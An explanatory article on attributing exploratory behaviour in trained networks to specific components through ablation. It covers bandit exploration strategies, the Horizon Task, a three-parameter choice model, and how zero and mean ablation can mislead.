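# Ablating model components to attribute exploratory behaviour to specific mechanisms

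## Exploration, model components and what ablation can show

An agent that chooses repeatedly among options with uncertain rewards will sometimes pass over the option that looks best. Psychologists and computer scientists call such choices exploratory. The agent may expect to learn something from the worse-looking option, its choices may be noisy, or it may have misjudged the rewards, and a single choice looks the same in all three cases. When the agent is an artificial neural network, researchers can switch off one part of the trained network, let it choose again, and compare its choices with those of the intact network. This procedure, called ablation, is not easily done with people. Researchers use it widely to attribute a model's behaviour to its parts, though no published study appears to have used it to separate information-seeking from random exploration within one trained model. The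 evidence therefore comes partly from ablation studies of related behaviours and partly from neuroscience.

### The explore-exploit problem

The simplest setting is the two-armed bandit, in which a player chooses between two slot machines, or arms. Each arm's rewards vary around an average that the player does not know, so every pull earns a reward and reveals a little about that arm. The player exploits by pulling the arm with the better record so far, and explores by pulling the other, which may earn less now but may turn out to be the better arm for later pulls. Exploring is worth more when more pulls remain. In *Random Exploration is Random*, Luo, Xiong and colleagues (2026) compare this to eating in an unfamiliar city, where trying a strange dish makes more sense for someone staying several months than for someone leaving tomorrow. Researchers often score a player by regret, the expected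 reward lost by not pulling the better arm every time.

Nobody can compute the best exploration strategy except in the simplest cases, so people, animals and programs use rules of thumb. Directed exploration favours an option for the information it offers, in addition to its expected reward. Random exploration makes choices more variable, regardless of which option is most informative.

The standard example of directed exploration is the upper-confidence-bound rule, or UCB. Tomov, Truong and colleagues (2020), in *Dissociable neural correlates of uncertainty underlie different exploration strategies*, write it as

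$$a_t = \arg\max_k \,[\,Q_t(k) + U_t(k)\,]$$

Here $Q_t(k)$ is the expected reward of arm $k$ at time $t$, and $U_t(k)$ is a bonus that grows with the player's uncertainty about that arm. In the Bayesian version, the bonus is proportional to $\sigma_t(k)$, the standard deviation of the player's belief about the arm's average reward. The rule is deterministic, so the same record always leads to the same choice of arm.

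Thompson sampling is the usual example of random exploration. The player draws one value for each arm from its belief about that arm, then takes the arm with the highest draw:

$$\tilde{Q}_t(k) \sim p(Q_t(k)), \qquad a_t = \arg\max_k \tilde{Q}_t(k)$$

With two arms and bell-shaped beliefs, this works out to a simple choice probability, which *Dopamine encoding of novelty facilitates efficient uncertainty-driven exploration* gives with an extra weight on the uncertainty:

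$$P(\text{arm 1}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{Q_1 - Q_2}{\sqrt{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.

UCB responds to the difference in uncertainty between the arms, while Thompson sampling responds to their total uncertainty. Suppose arm A has an expected reward of 6 with a standard deviation of 1, and arm B has 5 with a standard deviation of 3. With a bonus of one standard deviation, UCB scores A at 7 and B at 8, so it always picks B. Thompson sampling picks A about 62% of the time. If A's standard deviation also rises to 3, UCB switches to A, 9 against 8, because B is no longer the more uncertain arm. Thompson sampling then picks A about 59% of the time, slightly closer to chance.

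On a graph of choice probability against the difference in expected reward, a bonus shifts the curve sideways and extra randomness flattens it. Tomov and colleagues saw both effects in 31 people, though the evidence for flattening was weak when they compared the slopes directly (p = 0.07). The distinction between the two strategies is clear only with two arms, so a two-armed task is better for telling them apart. With three or more, Thompson sampling no longer always favours the arm with the highest expected reward, so *Dopamine encoding of novelty facilitates efficient uncertainty-driven exploration* does not classify it as strictly random exploration in the general case.

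### From the input to a choice

A neural network consists of simple units. Each unit sums the activities of the units that feed it, weighted by the strength of the connections, and outputs a nonlinear function of that sum (Botvinick, Wang and colleagues, 2020, *Deep Reinforcement Learning and its Neuroscientific Implications*). Training adjusts the weights. A component is any part of the trained network that a researcher can intervene on, from a single unit to a whole layer.

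A transformer, the design behind most large language models, might be given a prompt that lists twenty past pulls with their rewards and asks for the next arm. The model splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each into a vector. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream at that token's position, and every layer adds its output to the stream. Within a layer, attention heads carry information between positions, so a head might bring arm A's rewards to the last position, where the model produces its answer. The layer's neurons work on one position at a time and might turn those rewards into something like an average. Because each layer adds to the stream, a researcher can remove one head's contribution and let everything else run. They can also remove a direction in the residual stream, which is a pattern across the vector's entries that may represent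 a quantity such as uncertainty about an arm.

After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream at the final position into logits, one score for every token that could come next. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. If only the names of the two arms are in contention, with logits $z_A$ and $z_B$, then

$$P(A) = \frac{e^{z_A/T}}{e^{z_A/T} + e^{z_B/T}}$$

so the log-odds of A over B (the logarithm of the ratio between their probabilities) are $(z_A - z_B)/T$. The temperature $T$ is a setting outside the network. Finally a sampler draws one token from these probabilities. If A's logit is higher by 1, the sampler picks A 73% of the time at temperature 1 and 62% at temperature 2. As the temperature approaches zero it picks A always.

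Apart from small numerical differences, an ordinary transformer gives the same logits for the same prompt, and randomness enters only when a token is sampled. Ablation therefore can't identify a head or neuron that generates the randomness. A component can still widen or narrow the gap between the logits, which changes how much sampling affects the choice. An information bonus would instead raise the logit of the uncertain arm, and its effect would persist at temperature zero. Reasoning models complicate this because they sample a long stretch of intermediate text before naming an arm. Each sampled token becomes input for the next, so randomness can affect the choice well before the arm is named.

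A recurrent agent keeps its memory in a hidden state that it updates at every step. Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues built one for the two-armed bandit in *Learning to Reinforcement Learn* (2016). On each trial, the last reward, the last action and the trial number go into an LSTM, a recurrent network with gates that control what it keeps and forgets. Its 48 units update the hidden state, and a softmax layer turns that state into probabilities for the two arms. A researcher can ablate a unit, a direction in the hidden state or one of the inputs.

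Wang and colleagues trained the agent on 20,000 episodes of 100 pulls each, froze the weights, and tested it on new pairs of arms, so it could store what it learned about a new pair only in its hidden state. It still ended with less regret than UCB or Thompson sampling, and more than Gittins indices, the Bayesian-optimal method for this problem. This result averages the best five of 100 training settings, so it overstates how well a typical run does. Without the reward input, the agent performed at chance.

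### Why the training objective does not reveal the mechanism

The decision-pretrained transformer is a good reason to doubt that a model's training objective, such as a curiosity reward, shows whether the model has an information bonus inside it. In *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer on records of pulls and rewards from five-armed bandits to name the best arm, which they knew because they had set each arm's average reward. The objective contains no reward for exploring, and the model does not choose which arms to pull during this training because the records are made beforehand.

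The model then started on new bandits with an empty record and acted by sampling from its own output. Its regret matched that of UCB and Thompson sampling.

A model that predicts the best arm well has to spread its probability across the arms when it has little evidence about them. If it gives each arm exactly the probability that the arm is best, then sampling from its output is Thompson sampling. Lee and colleagues prove this equivalence under idealised conditions, chiefly that the model fits its training distribution perfectly. The exploration here depends on the sampler as much as on the network. If the sampler always takes the most probable arm, this source of variety disappears even though the weights are unchanged.

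Changing the training data while keeping the same objective also changed the behaviour. Lee and colleagues trained a second model on records that leaned towards good arms. When tested on fixed records of past pulls, it behaved like a pessimistic rule that picks the arm with the highest lower confidence bound, the opposite of UCB, while the first model still resembled Thompson sampling. In *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, Rentschler and Roberts (2025) found that an agent trained on a purely greedy objective still explored, so exploration does not require an exploration incentive.

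Even the equivalence proof establishes only the probabilities with which an ideal model chooses, not how its layers compute them. One network might represent a separate uncertainty for each arm, while another might use a shortcut that gives nearly the same probabilities. Low regret is even weaker evidence about the mechanism, because the model matched both a directed rule and a random one on the same test.

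### Ablating a trained model and retraining without a part

Finding the mechanism requires intervening on the network itself. In many machine-learning papers, however, an "ablation study" means leaving something out of the design or training recipe, training a new model, and comparing scores. Lee and colleagues made this kind of comparison when they replaced the training records from a reinforcement-learning algorithm with random ones and trained again. Performance dropped only marginally, and only in some settings, so training did not depend much on those records. The result does not show which attention heads the original model uses, because the new model could have learned a different solution.

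To ablate a component of a trained model, the researcher removes its contribution while the model runs, without retraining the model to compensate. If the model's preference for the uncertain arm disappears, the trained model was relying on that component for it, provided the removal did not break the model more generally.

Removing a part from a trained network and retraining without it can give opposite answers about whether the part matters. A network trained with a particular head may depend on it, even if a network retrained without that head would perform just as well. Part of the training procedure can also matter without leaving a component to remove. Wang and colleagues gave their agent a bonus for keeping its choices spread out, and reduced the weight of that bonus from 1 to 0 over the course of training. Retraining without the bonus would test whether training needed it, but removing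 parts of the finished network could only test for any habits the bonus had produced.

### How language models explore in 2026

Recent behavioural work mostly finds that language models explore too little. In *Failing to Explore*, JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) gave models a fixed number of queries to find a narrow peak on a hidden curve, a rich branch in a tree full of traps, or an assignment of true and false values that satisfies hidden clauses. They compared the models with simple search rules a few lines long. With 36 queries on the tree, GPT-5 reached 0.58 of the maximum reward, against 0.94 for the simple rule. The gap was smaller on the hidden clauses, where GPT-5 reached 0.78 with 48 queries, against 0.84 for the simple rule. Extra queries helped the simple rules much more than they helped the two models tested over a range of query limits.

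Splitting the query budget gave a more informative result. When JafariRaviz and colleagues divided 48 queries on the tree task among four separate runs and kept the best outcome, GPT-5's score rose from 0.63 to 0.94, although an ideal searcher gains nothing from such a split. On the other two tasks, using four runs barely changed its score. A long history of its own queries seems to keep the model committed to its early choices. However, GPT-5 ran at minimal reasoning effort and is well behind the best models of late 2026.

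Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, tested newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on choosing experiments from seven datasets in chemistry, biology and materials. The models' written reasoning referred to exploration in 92% of cases. A second language model scored how strongly each piece of reasoning expressed an intention to explore. These scores did not correlate with the novelty or rarity of the candidates then chosen, and correlated only weakly with how much unexplored search space those candidates covered.

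Akke and colleagues describe a gap between intention and ability, rather than models saying one thing and doing another. In their account, the models try to explore but cannot pick out the uncertain candidates, because they cluster their choices around data already in the prompt. As evidence, they report that when they removed the history from the prompt and left the model a statistical tool fitted to the same data, the model favoured uncertain candidates about as much as a Thompson sampler does. This is suggestive, but a model without the raw data has to rely on the tool, and the tool can recommend uncertain candidates by itself. Whether or not their account is right, a stated intention to explore is poor evidence about what drives a choice.

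Other tests measure how much or how well a model explores, but they do not separate directed from random exploration. *Semantic Bandits* (2026) dropped its two models with eight billion parameters because they explored too little. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), agents that chose which peers to work with did worse than random selection in one setting. *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (2026) planted solutions in the agents' environments. On the AppWorld benchmark, every model came across these solutions in over 90% of runs but used them in at most 6.3%.

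### Three explanations of one exploratory choice

Suppose a model pulls arm B although arm A has the better record. One explanation is an information bonus, meaning that the model added to B's estimated value because it had less data on B. In that case, it would have chosen A if it had the same amount of data on both arms.

Another possible explanation for choosing B is decision noise, where the model assigns A a higher value but picks B by chance. *Separating random and deterministic sources of computational noise in explore-exploit decisions* describes this as noise added to the value of each option, so that the worse option sometimes scores higher. Over many runs of the same prompt, the model should choose A more often than B.

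The model may instead have been trying to exploit but rated B higher because it misread the record, gave too much weight to the last few pulls, or mixed up the arms. In work on people, *Adaptive tuning of human learning and choice variability to unexpected uncertainty* gives this kind of error its own parameter, a learning noise separate from the noise at the moment of choice. The two are hard to tell apart from behaviour. Luo and colleagues tested whether flexible neural networks could find hidden order in the seemingly random choices of 1,392 people. The networks predicted 81% of choices when people had one free choice and 73% of first choices when they had six, and the standard model showed a similar gap. This favours real randomness in human exploration, though a pattern that all the networks missed would produce the same result.

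With a language model, the experimenter can read the logits directly and so exclude the sampler's randomness. It is harder to distinguish exploration from errors in the model's reward estimates. An error that favours the less familiar arm looks like an information bonus, and one that varies from record to record looks like noise. An ablation that only makes the model read the rewards less accurately will also make it choose the worse-looking arm more often, and an experimenter who simply counts exploratory choices would mistake this for a change in exploration.

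## Measuring exploration before and after an ablation

An ablation can remove a model's information bonus, add noise to its choices, or make it misread rewards. To tell these effects apart, an experimenter needs situations in which they lead to different choices, which ordinary bandit play rarely provides. A competent player pulls the better-looking arm more often, so the arm that looks worse is usually also less familiar, and a pull of that arm could come from an information bonus or from noise.

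### The Horizon Task

Wilson, Geana and colleagues (2014), in *Humans Use Directed and Random Exploration to Solve the Explore–Exploit Dilemma*, used the Horizon Task to remove this overlap. It is now one of the most common bandit tasks in research on people, according to *Model-based exploration is measurable across tasks but not linked to personality* (2025). A participant plays many short games, each with two new slot machines. The computer dictates the first four pulls of every game. In the unequal condition the participant pulls one machine once and the other three times, and in the equal condition each machine twice. The participant then makes either one or six free choices, and knows beforehand how many. In the data that Luo and colleagues pooled, one machine paid 40 or 60 points on average, and the other's average was 4 to 30 points higher or lower. Individual payouts varied around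 each machine's average with a standard deviation of 8 points.

Because the computer sets the early pulls, how much a participant knows about a machine no longer depends on how well it pays. The machine with only one pull is as likely to look better as worse. Researchers mostly analyse the first free choice, because after that, what participants know again depends on their own choices. In the unequal condition, picking the machine with one pull counts as information seeking. In the equal condition, neither machine offers more information, so picking the one with the lower average counts as random.

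Games with a single free choice serve as a baseline, because the participant has no later choice in which to use new information. Even in these games, some people prefer or avoid the unfamiliar machine, and everyone's choices vary somewhat. *The effect of atomoxetine on random and directed exploration in humans* (2017) uses the one-choice games to correct for both tendencies. *A causal role for right frontopolar cortex in directed, but not random, exploration* (2017) measures directed exploration as the increase in information seeking from one-choice to six-choice games, and random exploration as the corresponding increase in choices of the lower-paying machine. Neuroscientists have used these two differences to study the effects of brain stimulation and drugs.

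The differences alone can be misleading after an ablation. If the ablation stops the model from reading how many pulls remain, the model will play both kinds of game alike. Both differences then vanish, even if whatever produces the bonus and the noise still works. Reporting the one-choice and six-choice results separately makes this case easier to spot.

In *Modeling Human Exploration Through Resource-Rational Reinforcement Learning*, Binz and Schulz (2022) trained recurrent networks under different limits on description length, the amount of information needed to store the weights, and then gave them the Horizon Task. Directed and random exploration were both more frequent in six-choice games. As the limit loosened, the rise in directed exploration grew, while the rise in random exploration stayed about the same (p = 0.89 for any change). One measure can therefore change without the other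 in artificial agents. However, the study trained networks under each limit rather than removing parts from a finished one, so this is not yet evidence about ablation.

### What regret and action counts miss

Regret can be low without any exploration. *Semantic Bandits* gave language models three arms that paid 75, 50 and 25 points and named them "Highest", "Intermediate" and "Lowest". When the names matched the payouts, Qwen3-32B had a regret of 0.00, on a scale where 1 means pulling the worst arm every time. UCB, which ignores names, scored 0.15. When the experimenters swapped the names of the best and worst arms, Qwen3-32B's regret rose to 0.79. An ablation that only made the model insensitive to names would raise its regret in the first case and lower it in the second. The number of different arms a model tries is no more specific to one mechanism, because a player with an information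 bonus and a player who pulls at random will both soon try all three.

Reward is also a noisy measure over short runs. In *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024) gave models five arms, one of which paid out 60% of the time and the others 40%. Over 100 rounds with the plainest prompt, GPT-4's median reward was 0.63, on a scale where 0 is the expected reward for never choosing the best arm and 1 for always choosing it. Thompson sampling's was 0.47. Yet in five of its ten runs, GPT-4 never chose the best arm in the last 50 rounds, which happened in only 1% of Thompson sampling runs. In runs of 500 rounds, GPT-4's rewards did reflect this failure to choose the best arm.

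They therefore measured two kinds of failure directly. A suffix failure at round $t$ means that the player never chooses the best arm from round $t$ to the final round $T$. Over $N$ runs, its frequency is

$$\text{SuffFailFreq}(t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{R=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[\text{best arm never chosen in rounds } t \text{ to } T \text{ of run } R]$$

Krishnamurthy and colleagues usually report it at the halfway point. In a uniform-like failure, the player keeps choosing all arms about equally often and never settles on the good ones. To detect it, they take the share of rounds that went to the least-chosen arm, average it over runs, and multiply by the number of arms $K$:

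$$K \cdot \text{MinFrac}(t) = \frac{K}{N}\sum_{R=1}^{N} \min_a f_a(t,R)$$

where $f_a(t,R)$ is the share of the first $t$ rounds of run $R$ in which the player chose arm $a$. The result is 1 for perfectly even choices and should fall as a player learns. When the experimenters asked GPT-4 for probabilities over the arms and sampled from those, suffix failures disappeared, but this measure stood at 0.41 after 100 rounds, against 0.28 for Thompson sampling and 0.18 for UCB. In longer runs it did not come down.

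GPT-4 is long out of date, but both measures are still useful for describing what an ablated model does over a long run. They are much less useful for explaining why it does it. A model may get stuck on a poor arm because the ablation removed an information bonus, or because it removed noise that would eventually have led the model to try another arm. A model can also choose the arms about equally often because of extra noise or because it can't tell good rewards from bad.

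### A choice model with three parameters

A simple model of the first free choice keeps these possibilities apart. It gives the log-odds of choosing option A over option B as

$$\log\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = \frac{\gamma\,\Delta V + \beta\,\Delta U}{\tau}$$

Here $\Delta V$ is A's average payout so far minus B's, in points. $\Delta U$ is the information difference, which is +1 if A is the more informative option, −1 if B is, and 0 if the agent has seen both equally often. The value gain $\gamma$ sets how strongly payouts affect the choice, $\beta$ is the information bonus, and $\tau$ is the decision noise.

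If an agent with $\gamma = 1$, $\beta = 4$ and $\tau = 4$ has received the same average reward from both options and A is more informative, the log-odds of A are 4/4 = 1, so the agent picks A with probability 0.731. If it has seen both equally often and A's average reward is 8 points lower, the log-odds are −8/4 = −2 and the probability is 0.119. The table gives these two probabilities after four possible kinds of damage. Its last two columns show what an analyst would estimate if they assumed the value gain was still 1.

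| Change to the agent | Picks the informative option at equal value | Picks the option worth 8 points less at equal information | Estimated bonus | Estimated noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.731 | 0.119 | 4 | 4 |
| Bonus removed ($\beta = 0$) | 0.500 | 0.119 | 0 | 4 |
| Noise doubled ($\tau = 8$) | 0.622 | 0.269 | 4 | 8 |
| Value gain halved ($\gamma = 0.5$) | 0.731 | 0.269 | 8 | 8 |
| Value gain removed ($\gamma = 0$) | 0.731 | 0.500 | no finite value | no finite value |

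Doubling the noise lowers information seeking from 0.731 to 0.622 even though the bonus is intact, so someone who measured only information seeking would conclude that the ablation had removed part of the bonus. Halving the value gain and doubling the noise both raise choices of the worse option to 0.269, so that measure alone cannot distinguish a model that chooses more randomly from one that has become less sensitive to points. Measuring both probabilities distinguishes all four kinds of damage, at least when the ablation changes only one parameter.

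The first probability has to come from games in which the payouts are equal. If the experimenter instead averages over games in which the informative option has paid 8 points more and games in which it has paid 8 points less, the intact agent picks the informative option 61.1% of the time. That rises to 69.0% if an ablation halves the value gain, and to 73.1% if it removes the gain entirely. An ablation that only damaged the agent's use of rewards would therefore seem to have increased directed exploration.

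An experimenter working with an artificial agent can avoid this by writing the record of payouts directly. For example, the record might show that machine A paid 50 on its single pull and that machine B paid 44, 50 and 56 on its three.

Equal averages still do not guarantee equal expected rewards, because an agent may have prior expectations. Suppose it expects machines to pay about 50 points, and both this expectation and the payouts have a standard deviation of 8. If it updates by Bayes' rule, it expects 58 from a machine after a single payout of 66, but 62 after three payouts averaging 66. This 4-point gap cancels the bonus, so the agent appears to have none. If both machines average 34, the agent expects 4 points more from the less familiar machine, and the bonus appears twice as large. Using as many records above the agent's expectation as below it cancels the effect in the log-odds.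 For an agent trained on this task, 50 is a reasonable guess at that expectation.

### Choices identify only ratios

Multiplying $\gamma$, $\beta$ and $\tau$ by the same number does not change any choice probability, so even unlimited choice data can determine only the ratios $\gamma/\tau$, the sensitivity to points, and $\beta/\tau$, the sensitivity to information.

Luo and colleagues handle this by fixing the value gain at 1, as is usual for the Horizon Task. The bonus and the noise are then measured in points, so a bonus of 4 means that the agent gives up 4 points of expected reward for the more informative option. This convention is sensible for an intact agent, but it can give odd results after an ablation. In the table's fourth row, halving the value gain appears to double both the bonus and the noise. The agent does now give up 8 points for information, but only because expected reward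 has half as much weight in its choices.

Reporting the two ratios before and after the ablation is safer. If only $\beta/\tau$ falls, the model has lost sensitivity to information. If only $\gamma/\tau$ falls, it has lost sensitivity to points. If both fall by the same proportion, either the model has become noisier or it has lost both sensitivities equally. Choice data cannot distinguish these last two cases, because both give the same choice probabilities in every game. The experimenter needs other evidence, such as whether the ablated model can still name the machine with the higher average, or how it does on tests of unrelated abilities.

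The model also has no term for position bias. Luo and colleagues include one for a tendency to choose left or right. A language model might similarly be biased towards the option listed first in the prompt. Swapping the order in half the prompts, or adding a similar term, keeps this bias from distorting the other estimates.

### Regressions on uncertainty

The Horizon Task treats information as a three-way condition. Many studies of bandit play instead calculate how uncertain a player should be about each arm. Tomov and colleagues fitted people's choices with

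$$P(A) = \Phi\!\left(w_1 V + w_2 RU + w_3 \frac{V}{TU}\right)$$

where $V$ is the difference in expected reward, the relative uncertainty $RU = \sigma_A - \sigma_B$ is the difference between the two standard deviations, and the total uncertainty is $TU = \sqrt{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}$. With $w_3 = 0$ the formula describes a noisy version of UCB. With $w_1 = w_2 = 0$ and $w_3 = 1$ it is Thompson sampling, and with only $w_1$ left it describes a player whose noise is constant.

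Apart from a slightly different curve, $w_2 RU$ corresponds to $\beta\Delta U/\tau$ in the choice model, and $w_1 + w_3/TU$ corresponds to $\gamma/\tau$. The regression therefore splits sensitivity to value into a fixed part and a part that weakens as total uncertainty grows. An ablation could remove the second part without changing the average amount of noise. The Horizon Task would probably not detect this, because total uncertainty differs little between its conditions. With payouts that scatter by 8 points and no prior expectations, it is 8 points in the equal condition and 9.2 in the unequal one. Total uncertainty would vary much more if some records had one pull of each arm, giving 11.3 points, and others had eight pulls of each, giving 4.

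Binz and Endres (2019), in *Where Do Heuristics Come From?*, fitted this regression to choices they had simulated with known algorithms, and could distinguish the algorithms by their fitted weights. Running the same check before an ablation study takes little compute and shows whether the experimenter can use the chosen records to recover a bonus, and a change in the bonus, from an agent with known parameters.

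The problem of ratios remains, because extra noise shrinks all the weights together. Binz and Schulz found small weights in their most tightly limited networks and took them as a sign of noisy behaviour. Weights can also be small because the regression takes its values and uncertainties from an ideal Bayesian learner that sees the same record, rather than from the agent. If an ablation makes the agent ignore half the record, its estimates diverge from the ideal learner's, and the weights can shrink even though the agent follows its own estimates as closely as before. Fitting the regression to free play also brings back the overlap between reward and familiarity, so records with dictated pulls are preferable here too.

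### Reading probabilities directly

Researchers have to estimate a person's choice probabilities from many choices, but they can read most networks' probabilities directly. Sampling 100 choices from the intact agent and 100 from the agent with doubled noise would give a difference in information seeking of about 0.11, with a standard error of about 0.07, which is too imprecise to be much use. Running each network once on the same record gives the exact difference.

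For a language model, the experimenter takes the logits at the position where the model names its choice. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) computes choice probabilities this way, using a softmax over the model's entire vocabulary. The log-odds between two options depend only on their two logits, but the total probability of the two names is also worth recording, because a sharp fall after an ablation may mean that the model is no longer answering the question. When a name consists of several tokens, its probability is the product of each token's probability given the ones before it.

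Recording only the top-ranked option at temperature zero discards much of this information. Krishnamurthy and colleagues used temperature zero to isolate what they call deliberate exploration, and it is a reasonable way to see whether a model ever favours the less familiar arm. But doubling $\tau$ never changes the sign of the log-odds, so at temperature zero the intact agent and the noisier one choose identically in every game. The sampler's temperature affects a single choice in the same way as $\tau$, so the experimenter has to keep it fixed when comparing the two networks.

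Log-odds are also convenient because they are a linear function of $\Delta V$ and $\Delta U$ in the choice model, so an ordinary linear regression over a few hundred records yields both ratios. The regression shows how far each record's log-odds are from the fitted values, which choices alone would not show.

This shortcut does not work for reasoning models, because the logits at the end give only the probability of an answer after one line of reasoning. The log-odds after that line may be extreme even when the average probability across many lines is near one half. The experimenter therefore has to sample many lines of reasoning and average the probabilities.

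### Fixed records and free play

Giving the intact and ablated networks identical records isolates the immediate effect of the ablation. Once the networks play freely, their records diverge. Suppose the agent from the table starts an unequal game in which both machines have paid the same on average. It picks the less familiar machine 73% of the time with its bonus intact and 50% of the time without it. After that choice, its record shows two pulls of one machine and three of the other, whereas picking the more familiar machine would make it one and four. By the second free choice, the two versions differ in their records as well as in how they choose, and the gap can widen with every pull.

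Free play is still necessary, because predicting a person's recorded choices well does not guarantee that a model will behave sensibly when it makes its own. Namazova and colleagues illustrate this with a rule that repeats the last choice. If the better machine changes halfway through the game and the person switches to it, the rule mispredicts only the switch, but it may never switch when it plays by itself.

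They found a similar contrast in Centaur, a language model fine-tuned on human choices from 160 experiments, including the Horizon Task. Given people's records, Centaur predicted their next choices about as well as a standard learning model. Playing on its own, it showed no human-like difference between one-choice and six-choice games, and its choices did not improve over a game as people's do. Researchers who ablated Centaur using only human records would have been looking for the source of an effect that it does not produce in its own play. The prompt in these tests also carried over between games, so it contained the model's own earlier choices even at the first free choice of a later game. Clearing the prompt after each game would avoid that.

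It is also hard to choose where fixed records should come from. Krishnamurthy and colleagues compared GPT-3.5's single decisions on records from several sources with those of standard algorithms. The results depended so strongly on the source that the researchers could not reliably distinguish the model from the algorithms. A model may also respond strangely to a record it would never have produced itself. To check an ablation, researchers can let the intact and ablated models play freely, then show each one the other's records. If the intact model makes the same poor choices when given the ablated model's record, the ablation did its harm through the earlier pulls in that record. If the intact model chooses better, the ablated model is still choosing differently on the same evidence.

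### Option names and false noise

The choice model assumes that only payouts and familiarity matter, but wording also affects a language model's choices. *Semantic Bandits* shows this in more detail than any other study so far. It compared arms named with random strings, such as "f4tjo5", with arms whose names express rank, praise or blame, or knowledge of the world, such as "Productive Grassland" and "Arid Desert" for two fields. Models tended to stay with whichever arm had the most promising name. The effect was large for Qwen3-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B and usually small for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. But when Gemini recommended clothes with realistic names, its regret was 0.07 when the names were helpful and 0.56 when they were misleading. Each condition had only ten runs, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the largest differences are unlikely to be due to chance.

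Random strings are therefore the better default, although OLMo explored poorly even with those. The models also explored more when payouts were negative, even though subtracting 100 points from every arm leaves the differences between arms unchanged. An ablation that impaired a model's reading of minus signs could appear to change exploration if the experimenter tested only negative payouts.

Shuffling the names between options does not fully solve the problem. Suppose the agent from the table treats a pleasant name as worth 8 extra points, and the experimenter gives that name to each option half the time. At equal value, the agent picks the informative option with probability 0.953 when it has the pleasant name and 0.269 when the other option has it, which averages 0.611. It picks the option worth 8 points less with an average probability of 0.259. Doubling the agent's noise would give almost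 the same figures, 0.622 and 0.269, but its noise has not changed. An ablation that removed the agent's response to names would therefore appear to halve its decision noise. Averaging the log-odds instead of the probabilities avoids this mistake. In the equal-value games, the log-odds are 3 and −1, which average to 1, the same as without the names.

Other predictable influences can be mistaken for noise in the same way. Binz and Endres's learned agents always chose the arm they valued most, so they had no decision noise once their weights were set. The regression still fitted a smooth probability curve to their choices, because it treats any variation it cannot predict as random.

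No one can list every such influence in people. In an earlier experiment that Luo and colleagues discuss, participants played identical games more than once. Some of the apparent randomness recurred, but much of it did not. Luo and colleagues' neural networks also captured structure that the usual choice model had treated as noise. With information about which participant was choosing, the networks scored between 0.312 and 0.385 on a standard measure of fit, compared with 0.217 for the choice model.

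Even so, first choices in six-choice games remained harder to predict than choices in one-choice games. This gap appeared in each participant's first game and remained when the networks could use earlier games. Choices also became more predictable as fewer pulls remained, which fits with people choosing more randomly when exploration is worth more. Any undetected pattern in the choices may depend on factors that Luo and colleagues did not record, such as gaze, fidgeting or boredom.

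With an ordinary transformer, any scatter around the fitted line comes from something in the prompt that the choice model leaves out, so an experimenter can look for the source by changing the names, the order of the payouts or the position of the options one at a time. If an ablation flattens the line without adding scatter, the model responds less to payouts overall. If the slope stays the same and the scatter grows, the ablation has more likely disturbed how the model processes individual records. The model's sampled choices would look noisier in both cases.

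## Removing a component or replacing its activity

Later layers still need a vector from an ablated attention head, so the experimenter has to replace the head's output with something, such as zeros, its average output, or its output on another prompt. The wrong replacement can make a head that carries only an information bonus and a side preference seem to control decision noise.

### Zero and mean ablation

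Zero ablation replaces a component's activity $a(x)$ on prompt $x$ with zero. Mean ablation replaces it with the average over a set of prompts $D$:

$$a(x) \rightarrow 0 \qquad \text{or} \qquad a(x) \rightarrow \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D}[a(x')]$$

Zero ablation and mean ablation both remove everything the component conveys about the particular prompt. Zero ablation also removes the part of the component's output that is the same on every prompt, while mean ablation keeps that part.

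For example, the agent with a bonus of 4 and a noise of 4 has log-odds of $\Delta V/4 + \Delta U$ for option A. Suppose one head supplies the whole bonus but also favours A, the option listed first, so it adds $3 + \Delta U$ to A's log-odds. The rest of the network adds $\Delta V/4 - 3$, and the $-3$ cancels the head's preference for the first option.

The head adds 4 when A is the less familiar option and 2 when B is, which amounts to a constant 3 plus or minus 1. Zeroing the head removes both parts. Without the 3 to offset the −3 from the rest of the network, the agent picks B 95% of the time at equal value, whichever option is less familiar. Mean ablation fixes the head's contribution at 3, so it removes only the part that depends on familiarity and produces exactly the agent without a bonus.

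If the experimenter zeroed the head and only counted choices, the agent would also seem much noisier. It would pick the option worth 8 fewer points in 36.9% of choices, averaged over both orders, up from 11.9%. A regression with a position term would correctly attribute the increase to a side preference, but only if the missing 3 has no other effects inside the network.

Zeroing can also mislead a search for the right head. Suppose a second head adds a constant 5 to A's log-odds and carries no information about the record. Zeroing this head changes the log-odds by 5, while zeroing the head with the bonus changes them by 4 or 2, so the second head ranks first. Under mean ablation, the second head has zero effect.

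Zero ablation and mean ablation gave conflicting results in much this way in an experiment on one layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model. The experiment tested which head drove a learned feature that responds to repeated words. Zeroing head 3 cut the feature's activity by 57%, while mean ablation of the same head raised it by 7%. The largest change under mean ablation was a 14% rise from head 2, which had almost no effect when zeroed. Zero ablation alone would have seemed to show clearly that head 3 drove the feature. This is a single case, however, and does not involve exploration.

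Such disagreements probably arise in part because a head rarely outputs exactly zero in normal use. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) explains that zeroing even an irrelevant head can push later, relevant components outside their usual range. When the researchers used zero ablation to reduce a model to the parts needed for a task, they had to keep more components to maintain good performance.

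Mean ablation requires a balanced set of prompts. If A were the less familiar option in every prompt, the head's average contribution would be 4, and mean ablation would change nothing. If A were less familiar in three quarters, the average would be 3.5, and the ablated agent would lean towards A by 0.5. Each option should therefore be the less familiar one equally often, and the prompts should line up word for word so that the experimenter can average at each token position separately.

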